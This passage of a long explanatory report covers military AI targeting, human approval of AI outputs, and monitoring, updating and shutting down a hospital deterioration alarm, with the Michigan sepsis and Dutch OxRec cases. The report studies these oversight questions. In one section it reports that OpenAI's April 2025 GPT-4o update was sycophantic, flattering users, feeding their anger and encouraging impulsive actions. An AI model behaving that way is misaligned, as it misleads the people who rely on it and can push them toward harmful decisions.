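The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 extra deaths come from the rise in that rate to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with so few strikes that difference could easily be due to chance.

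The increase in strikes could be an effect of Maven, which was meant to find more targets and find them faster. But The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command also gained authority to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each one, with or without AI.

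A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of changes that happen at about the same time. Monthly figures might help a little. If strikes and deaths began rising in the spring of 2017, the looser rules would be the likelier cause, whereas a rise that began only in 2018 would fit Maven better as the cause. A stronger test would compare strikes prepared with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could run that test, because it rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

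Shabibi draws a narrower conclusion, which the figures support: there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures don't support that claim, but they don't refute it either, because deaths might have risen further without Maven.

### Does a human approval step keep people in control?

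Military officials usually answer such worries by saying that a person approves each strike. In a video reported by DefenseScoop in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

Six months later, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough, because the person who approves may lack the time, information or ability to challenge the system's output (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses named in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university, and none was listed as speaking for the Pentagon.

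Cooper and the witnesses could both be right, because he described who has the authority and they described whether that person can use it. A 2019 raid in Syria shows the difference. While American special forces attacked Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi, a survivor named Barakat told the American public broadcaster NPR that he was a farm labourer on his way home and that the two friends with him died. The military rejected his claim of harm.

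The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that didn't show whether the people inside were enemies. The commander, who made the final decision, had to judge that during a raid, probably with little to go on beyond the vehicle's position and movement. To know whether his approval added any protection, an investigator would have to find out what else the commander could see and how long he had to decide.

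An organisation can calculate how much time its staff have for each approval. Suppose a force wants to approve 1,000 targets in a day and has ten officers on duty at all hours. That gives them 240 working hours, or a little over 14 minutes per target. If a proper check takes an hour, they can check only 240 targets and must either postpone the other 760 or approve them unchecked. Faster software doesn't let them check more targets unless it also shortens the check.

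Ukraine's armed forces work to even shorter deadlines. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* cites analysts who say that systems such as Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield, have cut decision cycles from hours to under 30 minutes, and to as little as five minutes at the tactical level. People may have spent some of the time saved waiting for reports, and cutting that wait wouldn't harm their judgement. The totals don't separate out how much of the remaining time is spent checking.

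Approvers also need information that doesn't come from the system. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The idea is sound, but "non-AI" is the wrong test, because the outdated label on the school in Minab came from a database that people maintained and might have passed. A better rule would require a second source that doesn't rely on the same original record, and would limit that source's age.

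Finally, the person must be free to refuse the system's advice. An officer who can approve with one click but must justify every refusal in writing has a reason to approve. Similarly, a nurse has a reason to act on an alarm if her manager counts the ones she closes without calling a doctor. An organisation can require the same short explanation for approvals and refusals, and make sure that a refusal delays the action until someone has dealt with the objection.

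None of this shows how many errors an approval step catches. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* calls the debate about human control in war "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical". The number of refusals is weak evidence, because if officers approve all 1,000 targets on a list, the list may have been excellent or the officers may not have checked it. To tell which, organisers of an exercise could hide 50 known errors among several hundred sound recommendations, have officers review them under realistic deadlines, and count how many of the errors they reject. If they reject 20, the approval step stops about 40% of errors of that kind. The organisers should also count the sound recommendations that officers reject, because someone who refuses everything would catch all 50 errors.

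### Remedies

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with a simulated AI's help. Some had to make an initial choice before seeing its suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with all these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed many. They also disliked the designs that worked best, so a hospital that judged prototypes by user satisfaction might choose a less effective one.

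Deciding before seeing the system's advice suits someone who reviews a treatment plan or a target. It doesn't suit the deterioration alarm as well, because the alarm is meant to alert the nurse to a patient she hasn't thought about. She could still examine the patient and record her own judgement before opening the list of readings that caused the alarm. Penda's assistant works similarly, commenting on what the clinician has already written.

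There is only weak evidence that showing the system's uncertainty improves decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying confidence or explanations made no clear difference to how well people and AI did together. Confidence figures can help only if they are well calibrated and the user can do something different when confidence is low. "12% risk" means little to a busy nurse. "About one in eight patients with this score becomes dangerously ill" is clearer, and the hospital could add an instruction, such as repeating the readings within an hour.

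Training works better when people experience the system's errors instead of only hearing about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced a few of its failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had taken a general course on AI and still followed bad advice, which also suggests that training should expose people to the specific errors their system makes.

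Some of those errors are already known from the silent trial of the deterioration alarm. Trainers could take 20 real cases from the trial, including some patients the model missed and some it flagged because a sensor had slipped. Nurses would decide what to do in each case before learning the outcome. At least some sessions should include a realistic proportion of errors. If the alarm is wrong in half the practice cases, nurses may learn to distrust it when it would have helped them.

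## How is the system kept fit for use after it goes live?

Nurses practise on mistakes from a silent trial, which tested one version of the model on one year's patients. Over time the patients, records, staff and model will change, and the trial's results will stop applying. The hospital has to notice when this happens, find out why, and repair the system without making it worse.

### How a working system goes stale

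Some changes affect the numbers that reach the model. If the laboratory switches its glucose results from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, a reading of 180 becomes 10, and a model trained on the old unit will treat it as dangerously low. No error message appears, because 10 is a valid number. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of how AI changes software engineering, lists this kind of silent corruption among the faults that organisations report most often.

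An input's meaning can also change while its format stays the same. Doctors order some blood tests mainly for patients who worry them, so a model may learn that the order itself is a warning sign. If the hospital later adds the test to every admission, the order no longer helps distinguish sick patients from well ones.

Changes in procedure can have a similar effect. If nurses start taking readings every two hours instead of every four, the model calculates twice as many scores. Each patient then has more chances to cross the threshold, so the system flags more patients although they are no sicker.

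The patients may change. If the share who deteriorate falls from 5% to 3%, perhaps because a new clinic treats the frailest people elsewhere, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 30% to about 20%, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Users change too. If a fifth of the nurses leave each year, only about half of those who trained with the system at launch will still be there after three years. Decisions can get worse as a result, even though the model hasn't drifted and is as accurate as before. A supplier may also replace the model with a new version.

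The outdated record of the school in Minab is a documented example of data going stale while a system was in use. That fault was in a database, but changed inputs can also ruin a learned model's output. This happened at the Toronto hospital during the silent trial, when its kidney model received images in a new format.

### What to check daily, and what has to wait

A monitoring plan lists what the hospital measures, how soon each figure is available and who has to read it. For the deterioration alarm it might look like this, again with invented figures:

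| Measure | Usual value | When a change shows | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a current score | 2% | Same day | Informatics staff on duty |
| Test alarms that reach a phone | All | Same day | Informatics staff on duty |
| Number of alarms | 26 a week | Within a week or two | Informatics staff and the responding nurse |
| Alarms that nurses close without calling a doctor (overrides) | 60% | Within a few weeks | Nurse in charge |
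| Alarms that are correct | 30% | After a month or more | A named doctor |
| Deteriorating patients whom the system flags | 80% | After about three months | The same doctor, with integrators and developers |

The daily figures are useful for detecting broken connections. If alarms arrive at random and average 26 a week, there will be 35 or more by chance in about one week in 20, so a fault that doubles the number to 52 will almost certainly stand out in the first week. But the figures can look normal while the model gets worse. When the share of deteriorating patients falls from 5% to 3%, alarms drop only from 26 to 23 a week, a change nobody would notice.

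Overrides are harder to interpret. A rise may mean that the model has become less accurate, or that a new team of nurses doesn't trust it. A fall to nearly zero is also a concern, because the nurses may have stopped checking the model's output. Somebody should read the reasons nurses give for their overrides and talk to a few of them before changing the model.

Automatic drift detectors, which compare today's data with the training data, can help with all of this. They also need testing, because many practical methods failed without any visible sign in experiments Alenezi cites. The integrator could feed a copy of the system a day's results with glucose in the wrong unit and see whether the detector reacts.

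### Five weeks to notice a clear fall

Outcomes take longer because chance affects them so much. Suppose the share of correct alarms really has fallen from 30% to 20%. The hospital wants to detect this with 80% probability, and accepts a 5% risk of a false warning when nothing has changed. The number of alarms it needs is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

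where *p*₀ is the old share and *p*₁ the new one. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false warning, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 0.30 and 0.20, *n* is about 120. At 26 alarms a week, that takes between four and five weeks.

The doctor would count the correct alarms among the last 120. She would expect 36 if the share of correct alarms were still 30% and 24 if it had fallen to 20%, and would investigate if there were 27 or fewer. She would have to wait until she knew what happened to the last of these patients, which may add a week or more.

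Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% takes about 500 alarms, or 19 weeks. Splitting the figures by ward is useful because a fault may affect only one. However, a ward with a tenth of the alarms would take almost a year to produce 120.

If the doctor runs the test on every new batch of 120 alarms, she will run it about 11 times a year. Each test has a 5% chance of giving a false warning when nothing is wrong, so the chance of at least one false warning in a year without problems is 43%. A warning should therefore start an investigation, but it is not enough on its own to justify stopping the system.

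The delay in detecting a decline matters less for false alarms than for missed cases. If the share of alarms that are correct falls from 30% to 20%, staff make about 12 extra unnecessary trips to a bedside over 120 alarms. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, the hospital needs data from about 110 deteriorating patients to detect the change, which takes 11 weeks. By then the system will have missed about 11 more of those patients than usual. Missed cases are also easier to overlook, since there is no alarm for anyone to complain about. To find them, someone has to go through the records of every patient who deteriorated and check whether an alarm came first.

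### When success looks like failure

All these tests assume that the records show whether an alarm was right. But an alarm is meant to get a patient treated before she becomes dangerously ill. If the treatment works, the record shows an alarm for a patient who stayed stable, which looks the same as a false alarm.

In the invented hospital, 400 of the 1,350 alarms in a year are correct. If nurses and doctors prevent 150 of those 400 patients from deteriorating, the records will show only 250 correct alarms, or 19%, when the specification required at least 25%. They will also show 350 deteriorating patients instead of 500, of whom the system flagged 250, or 71%, when the specification required at least 75%. The system will appear to fail both requirements only because it helped 150 patients.

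Retraining on these records could turn a good model into a dangerous one, even though retraining on recent data is the usual advice. Take 100 patients with fast breathing and falling blood pressure, of whom 40 would deteriorate without early treatment. The alarms lead staff to treat all 100 early, and only five deteriorate. A model that learns from these cases will estimate such patients' risk at 5%, below the 10% threshold. The next 100 patients like them set off no alarm, so nobody treats them early and 40 deteriorate.

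The records can also err in the other direction. If developers use "moved to intensive care" as the outcome, a doctor may respond to an alarm by moving a patient who would have recovered on the ward. The alarm then counts as correct because it caused the transfer. Alenezi, citing earlier research, warns that systems that influence their own training data can amplify their biases, and recommends that people sample and audit such data.

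The quickest remedy is for the nurse to record what she finds at the bedside before treatment begins. This takes her a minute and gives a result the same day. But she has just seen the alarm, so she may be inclined to agree with it. Two doctors could instead read the notes from a sample of cases, without seeing the score, and judge whether each patient was in danger when the alarm came. At 15 minutes a case, ten cases a week would take the two doctors five hours in total, and they would sometimes disagree.

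Developers can retrain the model on records from before the launch, or from wards that don't receive alarms yet. The system hasn't influenced the outcomes in those records, but the records get older every year, and there will be no new ones once every ward has the alarm. Developers can also include treatment in the model, so that it estimates what would have happened without treatment. This requires a statistician and some assumptions that nobody can fully check, because doctors treat the sickest patients first and the records don't show everything the doctors saw.

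Withholding a few alarms at random would give the cleanest evidence. At 5%, the hospital would withhold about 68 alarms a year. Around 20 of those patients would deteriorate, and by the figures above, an alarm would have prevented this in seven or eight of them. It would still take almost two years to collect 120 withheld alarms. Few hospitals would accept that for a system they believe in. Withholding alarms only for patients just above the threshold would do less harm. For this hospital, bedside records and a regular sample of notes are probably the best choice.

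### Changing the system without breaking it

Once the hospital knows the cause of a problem, it should try the smallest repair first, such as converting a value recorded in the wrong unit or training nurses who haven't been trained. If fewer patients now deteriorate but the model still ranks them well, recalibration may be enough. In the example where 3% of patients deteriorate instead of 5%, that means raising the threshold from a score of 10% to about 16%. Retraining the model changes far more, so it requires more testing.

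Every change needs a version number that covers more than the model. Alenezi defines a configuration as the code, the data, the rules that prepare the data, the trained model, any instructions to a language model, and the computing environment, because the system's behaviour depends on all of them. Suppose developers retrain the model after the laboratory's switch to the new glucose unit, and the new model performs poorly. If they restore the old model but leave the new unit in place, the original fault returns. Rollback, the return to a previous working version, therefore has to restore the whole configuration. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of design patterns from the research literature, recommends a registry that records which versions of the parts belong together.

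Developers then repeat the tests from before launch. They can do much of this in a day by running the new version on last year's frozen records. The new version should then run silently beside the old one for a while, and go to one ward before the rest. Software companies similarly send a small share of users to a new version and compare the results before moving everyone else. Alenezi cites an interview study in which engineers said they rely on staged release and quick rollback because they can't predict how a model will behave until it is in use.

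### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has formalised change control. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device, which is slow for a model that may need retraining every year. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer may then make those changes without applying again.

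FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the procedure at length. The current text is FDA's August 2025 version, which keeps the same three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The 2024 text divides the protocol into four components. For the deterioration alarm, a much shortened plan might read:

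| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain on newer records from adult general wards to reduce false alarms |
| Protocol: data | Use records from several hospitals; developers never see the test patients |
| Protocol: retraining | Start after a year, or earlier if monitoring shows drift |
| Protocol: evaluation | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity at most five percentage points below the original 80% |
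| Protocol: update | Tell users what has changed; track errors by version; return to the old version if a set limit is passed |
| Risks and benefits | Fewer wasted trips; possible loss of sensitivity in small groups of patients, so test these separately |

If a retrained model fails its evaluation and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA also expects each update to be compared with both the original version and the latest one. Suppose the limit is a five-point loss of sensitivity and each update loses two points. Every update would pass a comparison with its predecessor, but after five updates sensitivity would have fallen from 80% to 70%. The third update would fail a comparison with the original, because the total loss would then be six points.

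Even a five-point limit is hard to check. A test that usually passes a model with 80% sensitivity and rarely passes one with 75% needs about 440 deteriorating patients, which is most of a year's cases at the invented hospital. A three-point limit needs nearly 1,200, so a manufacturer will usually have to combine data from several hospitals. A model can do well on the combined data and still do badly at one hospital, so each hospital should run its own silent comparison before it accepts the update.

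The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with a hypothetical patient monitor similar to the deterioration alarm. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. In one scenario, the retrained model raises fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the agreed margin, so the manufacturer updates the device and tells its users. In another, retraining changes neither figure, but the manufacturer finds that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, confirm that the August 2025 version of the guidance also explains when a change needs a new application.

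The guidance consists of recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that meets the law. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has already authorised plans through all three of its main routes for reviewing devices. The procedure therefore works administratively, but monitoring is needed after each update to find out whether devices updated under such plans stay as safe as the originals.

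Some decision-support software falls outside these rules. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) explains that US law doesn't treat software as a medical device if it meets four conditions, including that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Such products presumably have no change control plan for the FDA to review, so a hospital that buys one should write an equivalent plan into the contract.

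Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that in the next 12 months the FDA aims to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives and to draft guidance on generative AI.

### When the supplier changes the model

Organisations that build on a supplier's language model may have no say in its updates, and a faulty update can pass the supplier's tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such update to GPT-4o, which the company released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

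OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

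OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night as a quick repair. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates.

At the time, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so OpenAI didn't have to wait weeks for enough cases, as the hospital does. But the user tests measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery, so more users would only have made the wrong result more precise. The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the old version and could switch everyone back to it.

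This account comes from OpenAI itself and concerns ChatGPT, a general product for the public. A similar update could be more dangerous and harder to notice for the government committee that relies on a one-page summary. If an analyst writes in his request that he expects an attack, a sycophantic model may select the messages that support him. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes said too little about the changes, so a customer in that position has to find the fault with its own tests.

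The integrator could add a test for this to the private set of cases. The test would give the model the same messages twice, once with a note that the analyst expects an attack and once with a note that he doesn't, and compare the two summaries. Several analysts should also use the new version for a few days, and the organisation should decide beforehand what to do if they dislike it but it scores well on the tests.

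The notice period in the contract has to be long enough for this work. If the supplier of the deterioration alarm gives 30 days' notice, the hospital can test the new version on old records but won't have time to test it on 120 live alarms. The hospital also needs the right to keep using the old version during testing, at least until the supplier withdraws that version altogether.

The FDA has begun to consider the same problem, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product. The paper sets no requirements.

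### Could maintenance work like a thermostat?

Alenezi proposes treating all this work as closed-loop control. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off, again and again. In the proposal, monitoring does the measuring, and the specification is the setting. When the system moves too far from it, a controller chooses whether to carry on, retrain, roll back, switch to a fallback or call a person. The aim is that at every time *t*

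*c*ₜ ∈ A(*S*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is the configuration in use, *S*ₜ is the specification at that time, and A(*S*ₜ) is the set of all configurations that meet it. The specification has a time as well, because the test cases and limits have to keep up with the patients and the law. A hospital that retests its model every year on the same old cases could keep passing while its real patients change.

The proposal's main practical merit is that it requires an organisation to prepare and test each response before the response is needed. Many of its parts, such as staged release and rollback, are already in common use, but nobody has yet tested the scheme as a whole. Alenezi's paper is a preprint with no new data, and it says that its design proposals have not yet been evaluated in real organisations. It also describes the existing evidence as mostly reviews, interviews, surveys and reports from single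 organisations, which show the direction of change but not how much these practices improve results.

The hospital also lacks the quick, roughly accurate reading that makes a thermostat work. Its measure of correct alarms is at least a month late, and it falls when staff do their jobs well. A controller that retrained the model whenever the recorded share of correct alarms dropped below 25% would have reacted to the 150 patients who were saved and trained the next model on their misleading records.

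Automatic responses make more sense where the signal arrives quickly and is hard to misread. Software can safely replace a score with "no current score" when readings are missing, and can block a new version that fails its tests. Retraining should wait until someone has read a sample of the patients' notes.

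## When should the system be switched off, and who may do it?

Nurses on the wards are still answering the alarm while two doctors read a sample of notes to find out whether it has become less accurate. Somebody has to decide whether the nurses should carry on until the doctors finish. Staff can withdraw one part of the system and leave the rest running.

### Five degrees of stopping

| Degree | In the hospital | What it preserves | What it risks |
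|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one kind of output | The phone shows the alarm and the readings, but no risk percentage | Warnings, and the nurses' routine | Whatever made the percentages wrong may affect the alarms too |
| Narrow the scope | Surgical wards lose the alarm and medical wards keep it | Warnings wherever the system still works | Nurses who move between wards may wait for an alarm that can't come |
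| Return to an earlier version | Informatics staff restore last year's configuration | Warnings on every ward | The old version may have the same fault, or may not fit today's data |
| Switch to the fallback | Nurses use the paper score and fixed rounds, while the model runs unseen | A familiar way to find sick patients, and data for the investigation | More work for nurses, and missed patients whom a sound model would have flagged |
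| Stop everything | Staff also shut down the scoring and its data links | The hospital's other computers, if a fault or an intruder could spread | No new data about the fault, and no scores for other systems that use them |

Switching off the system only where it is faulty does the least harm, but on the first day nobody may know how far the fault extends. If wrong scores turn up on one ward and nobody can explain them, it is safer to switch the whole hospital to the fallback. Each ward can have the alarm back once someone has checked it there.

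Switching off a model doesn't undo its earlier mistakes. A patient who wrongly got a low score the night before may not have been examined since. The shutdown procedure should therefore tell nurses which patients to see first, starting with those nobody has examined since the fault began.

Everyone involved must also use the same terms. Lu and colleagues describe an "AI mode switcher", which lets people turn a model on and off. It includes a kill switch, which turns the model off at once, and a "fallback", which returns the system to its previous state. In the hospital, "fallback" means the paper score. A nurse who asks the supplier for the fallback could get last month's model instead, so the contract should define each term.

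Staff must be able to cut off the system without cutting off anything else. Koch and Wellbrock recommend that each AI agent have its own identity in a company's systems, with access that the company can revoke. The deterioration alarm should likewise have its own account, which staff can close. If it reads patient records through an account that the laboratory also uses, closing that account would also stop the blood results.

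### How to write a stop criterion

The hospital's specification says that staff switch the system off if sensitivity falls below 65% over three months. This gives a signal and a limit, but it doesn't say who switches it off, how quickly, or what has to happen before it comes back. It is also far too slow for a sudden fault. A fuller criterion for a sudden flood of alarms might look like this:

| Part | Example |
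|---|---|
| Signal | Alarms since midnight (usually three or four), and what nurses found at the bedside |
| Limit | Twelve alarms, with no more than one of those patients getting worse |
| Action | Switch all wards to the fallback and keep the model running unseen |
| Time allowed | One hour after the twelfth alarm |
| Person with authority | The senior nurse on duty |
| Deputy at night | The doctor on call, if the senior nurse doesn't answer within 15 minutes |
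| Evidence needed to restart | Staff have found and repaired the cause; the repaired system gives correct scores on records from the day of the fault; it runs silently for a week with a normal number of alarms |

If alarms arrive at random, a properly working system will produce twelve in one day about once in six years. In practice such days will be more common, because alarms cluster. The bedside findings help staff tell a fault from a real emergency. When the system is working properly, three or four of the twelve patients would normally be getting worse. During a flu outbreak eight might be, and the hospital should then keep the alarm on and call in more nurses.

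A broken connection needs its own shutdown criterion because it produces no alarms. Test alarms are a better check than waiting for a day without alarms, since a working system will have about nine such days a year by chance. If two test alarms in a row fail to reach a phone, the ward goes back to the paper score until the connection works.

The limit for a slow decline should be stricter than the worst performance the hospital would accept. About 125 patients deteriorate in three months. If the system's true sensitivity has fallen to 65%, the sensitivity measured on those patients will be below 65% only about half the time, so the criterion in the specification would often miss the problem. A limit of 70% would catch it about seven times in eight, and would stop a system with a true sensitivity of 80% in fewer than one three-month period in 100.

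These figures hold only if the hospital counts patients who were in danger when the alarm came. In the earlier example, early treatment saved 150 patients a year and so lowered the recorded sensitivity to 71%. A limit of 70% would stop that system in more than a third of three-month periods, even though it was working well.

One person should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require two, such as a named doctor and the head of informatics, because a mistaken restart puts a faulty system back in front of nurses who now believe that someone has repaired it. A mistaken stop usually creates a few days of extra work for the hospital. The person authorised to stop the system also needs a working switch, and the law requires a means of stopping some systems. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the hospital should be able to block the alarms itself without waiting for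 the supplier.

### Stopping when nobody is sure

Staff will often have to decide before they know whether there is a fault. Let *q* be the chance that the system is faulty, and measure harm in the units used for the threshold, where a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 9. Suppose that a day with a faulty system does 18 units more harm than a day on the fallback, for example through one more missed patient and nine more wasted trips. A day without a sound system does 2 units more harm than a day with it. Investigation and repair take five days. The expected costs are:

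keep running: *q* × 18 × 5 = 90*q*

stop: (1 − *q*) × 2 × 5 = 10(1 − *q*)

Stopping is better when 90*q* is greater than 10(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* exceeds 10%. At 15%, the hospital should stop the system even though it is probably sound, because the expected loss is 13.5 units from running it and 8.5 from stopping it.

Now add a one-off cost of 10 for the switch itself, because nobody can find the paper forms and half the nurses have never used them. Stopping is now better only when

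90*q* > 10(1 − *q*) + 10

so the limit rises to 20%. At 15%, the hospital should now keep running a system that it would otherwise have stopped. Rehearsing the fallback reduces the cost of switching, which makes it reasonable to stop earlier.

The calculation treats this as a single decision for all five days. If informatics staff can find out by tomorrow whether the system is faulty, the hospital could also wait a day and stop only if they find a fault. The expected loss from waiting is then 28*q*, which covers one day's harm and the switch, while the expected loss from stopping at once is 10 + 2(1 − *q*). Waiting is better unless *q* exceeds 40%. If switching causes no loss, the threshold is 10% again, so a hospital with a rehearsed fallback has little reason to wait.

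To estimate *q*, staff need to know how often faults occur as well as how good their checks are. Suppose a serious fault is present on one day in 200, and a daily check detects four out of five such faults but gives a false warning on one fault-free day in 50. After a warning, the chance of a fault is only about 17%, because fault-free days are much more common. Suppose nurses also complain about strange alarms on 60% of faulty days and 10% of fault-free days. A complaint on the same day as the warning then raises the chance to about 55%, provided the nurses haven't heard about the warning.

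The harm figures are guesses too. If a faulty system did 9 units of harm a day, the limit, leaving out the harm from switching, would be 18%, and if it did 36, the limit would be about 5%. So a hospital can't justify a limit of exactly 10%, but waiting for proof is still a mistake when a fault would do much more harm than a few days of working on paper.

Even a confirmed fault doesn't justify switching the system off if going back to paper would do more harm. For example, if the share of correct alarms falls from 30% to 20%, nurses make about 12 extra wasted trips a month, or less than half a unit of harm a day. Doing without the system causes 2 units a day, so the hospital should keep it running while developers repair it.

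### How Michigan switched off its sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. According to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an account from the university's medical centre, nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that felt untenable. The hospital had a committee responsible for clinical AI, and it switched the alerts off between three and four weeks after the first patient with COVID-19 arrived.

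*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the spurious alerts to drift. The pandemic had changed who was in hospital and how strongly a fever indicated bacterial sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the letter, chaired the committee.

Singh and other researchers later counted the alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, in four systems including Michigan's:

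| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The nurses were right that alerts had increased. There were 43% more alerts, even though there were 35% fewer patients. But Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a model that was working properly would also have flagged a larger share of them. The increase therefore doesn't confirm the explanation in the 2021 letter.

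Stopping was probably reasonable either way. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a short-staffed hospital, and that its sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection, so they may not suit patients with COVID-19. The hospital also had little to lose by stopping, since the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in the earlier test there.

The weekly figures also suggest that the share of patients with an alert is a better signal than the number of alerts. Across the 24 hospitals, the number of alerts first rose above its earlier range two weeks after the first COVID-19 case. The share rose above its own range a week sooner, because the hospitals were already emptying. A hospital should therefore monitor both.

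What happened next is less clear. According to the 2021 letter, the committee decommissioned the model, but according to Wong and colleagues, the hospital paused it. When the alert count came out in November 2021, Singh told Piatek that the hospital "use[s]" an alerting threshold of 6, which suggests the alerts were running again. None of the three accounts gives a restart date or the evidence the committee required before restarting.

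Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report concerns and telling them what happened to each report. Nurses who never hear back may stop reporting, and the hospital would lose the kind of warning that mattered most at Michigan.

### Eight years with swapped formulas

The Dutch probation service, which advises prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders, ran a faulty system for much longer. Since 2018 it had used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. OxRec is a statistical formula, simpler than most hospital models, that uses details such as age, sex, and drug and alcohol use.

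In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) announced in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) that the formula in OxRec, a tool used by the probation service, had never predicted the risk of reoffending correctly. Someone had swapped the versions for prisoners and suspects. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of recommendations had misjudged the risk. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reports that the service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, so a quarter would be some 11,000 people a year. Most of the errors underestimated the risk, especially for drug users and people with severe mental illness.

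The inspectorate recommended that the probation service repair the OxRec formula quickly or suspend it. The three probation organisations paused it as soon as the report came out, according to ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. Four days later, the government's Algorithm Register listed OxRec as "in development". The inspectorate will check progress every six months.

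Too many alerts disturbed nurses at Michigan within weeks, whereas a risk score that is too low causes no immediate disturbance, and any reoffending may come years later. The probation officers could have noticed that many scores didn't match their own impressions. But ANP's *Inspectie berispt reclassering om algoritme over recidivekans* reports that they were told in an internal podcast that their own judgement without OxRec was about as reliable as tossing a coin. Staff who believe this have no reason to report a disagreement. They are also poorly prepared for a shutdown, when they would have to rely heavily on that judgement.

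Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times that the errors came from how the software was set up in the local system, and that the original developers had no part in that. His account fits the swapped formulas, which are an integration mistake. Calculating a few scores by hand from the developers' formula would probably have revealed the swap in 2018. His account does less to explain the inspectorate's other criticism, that important settings came from 16- to 24-year-old data on Swedish prisoners.

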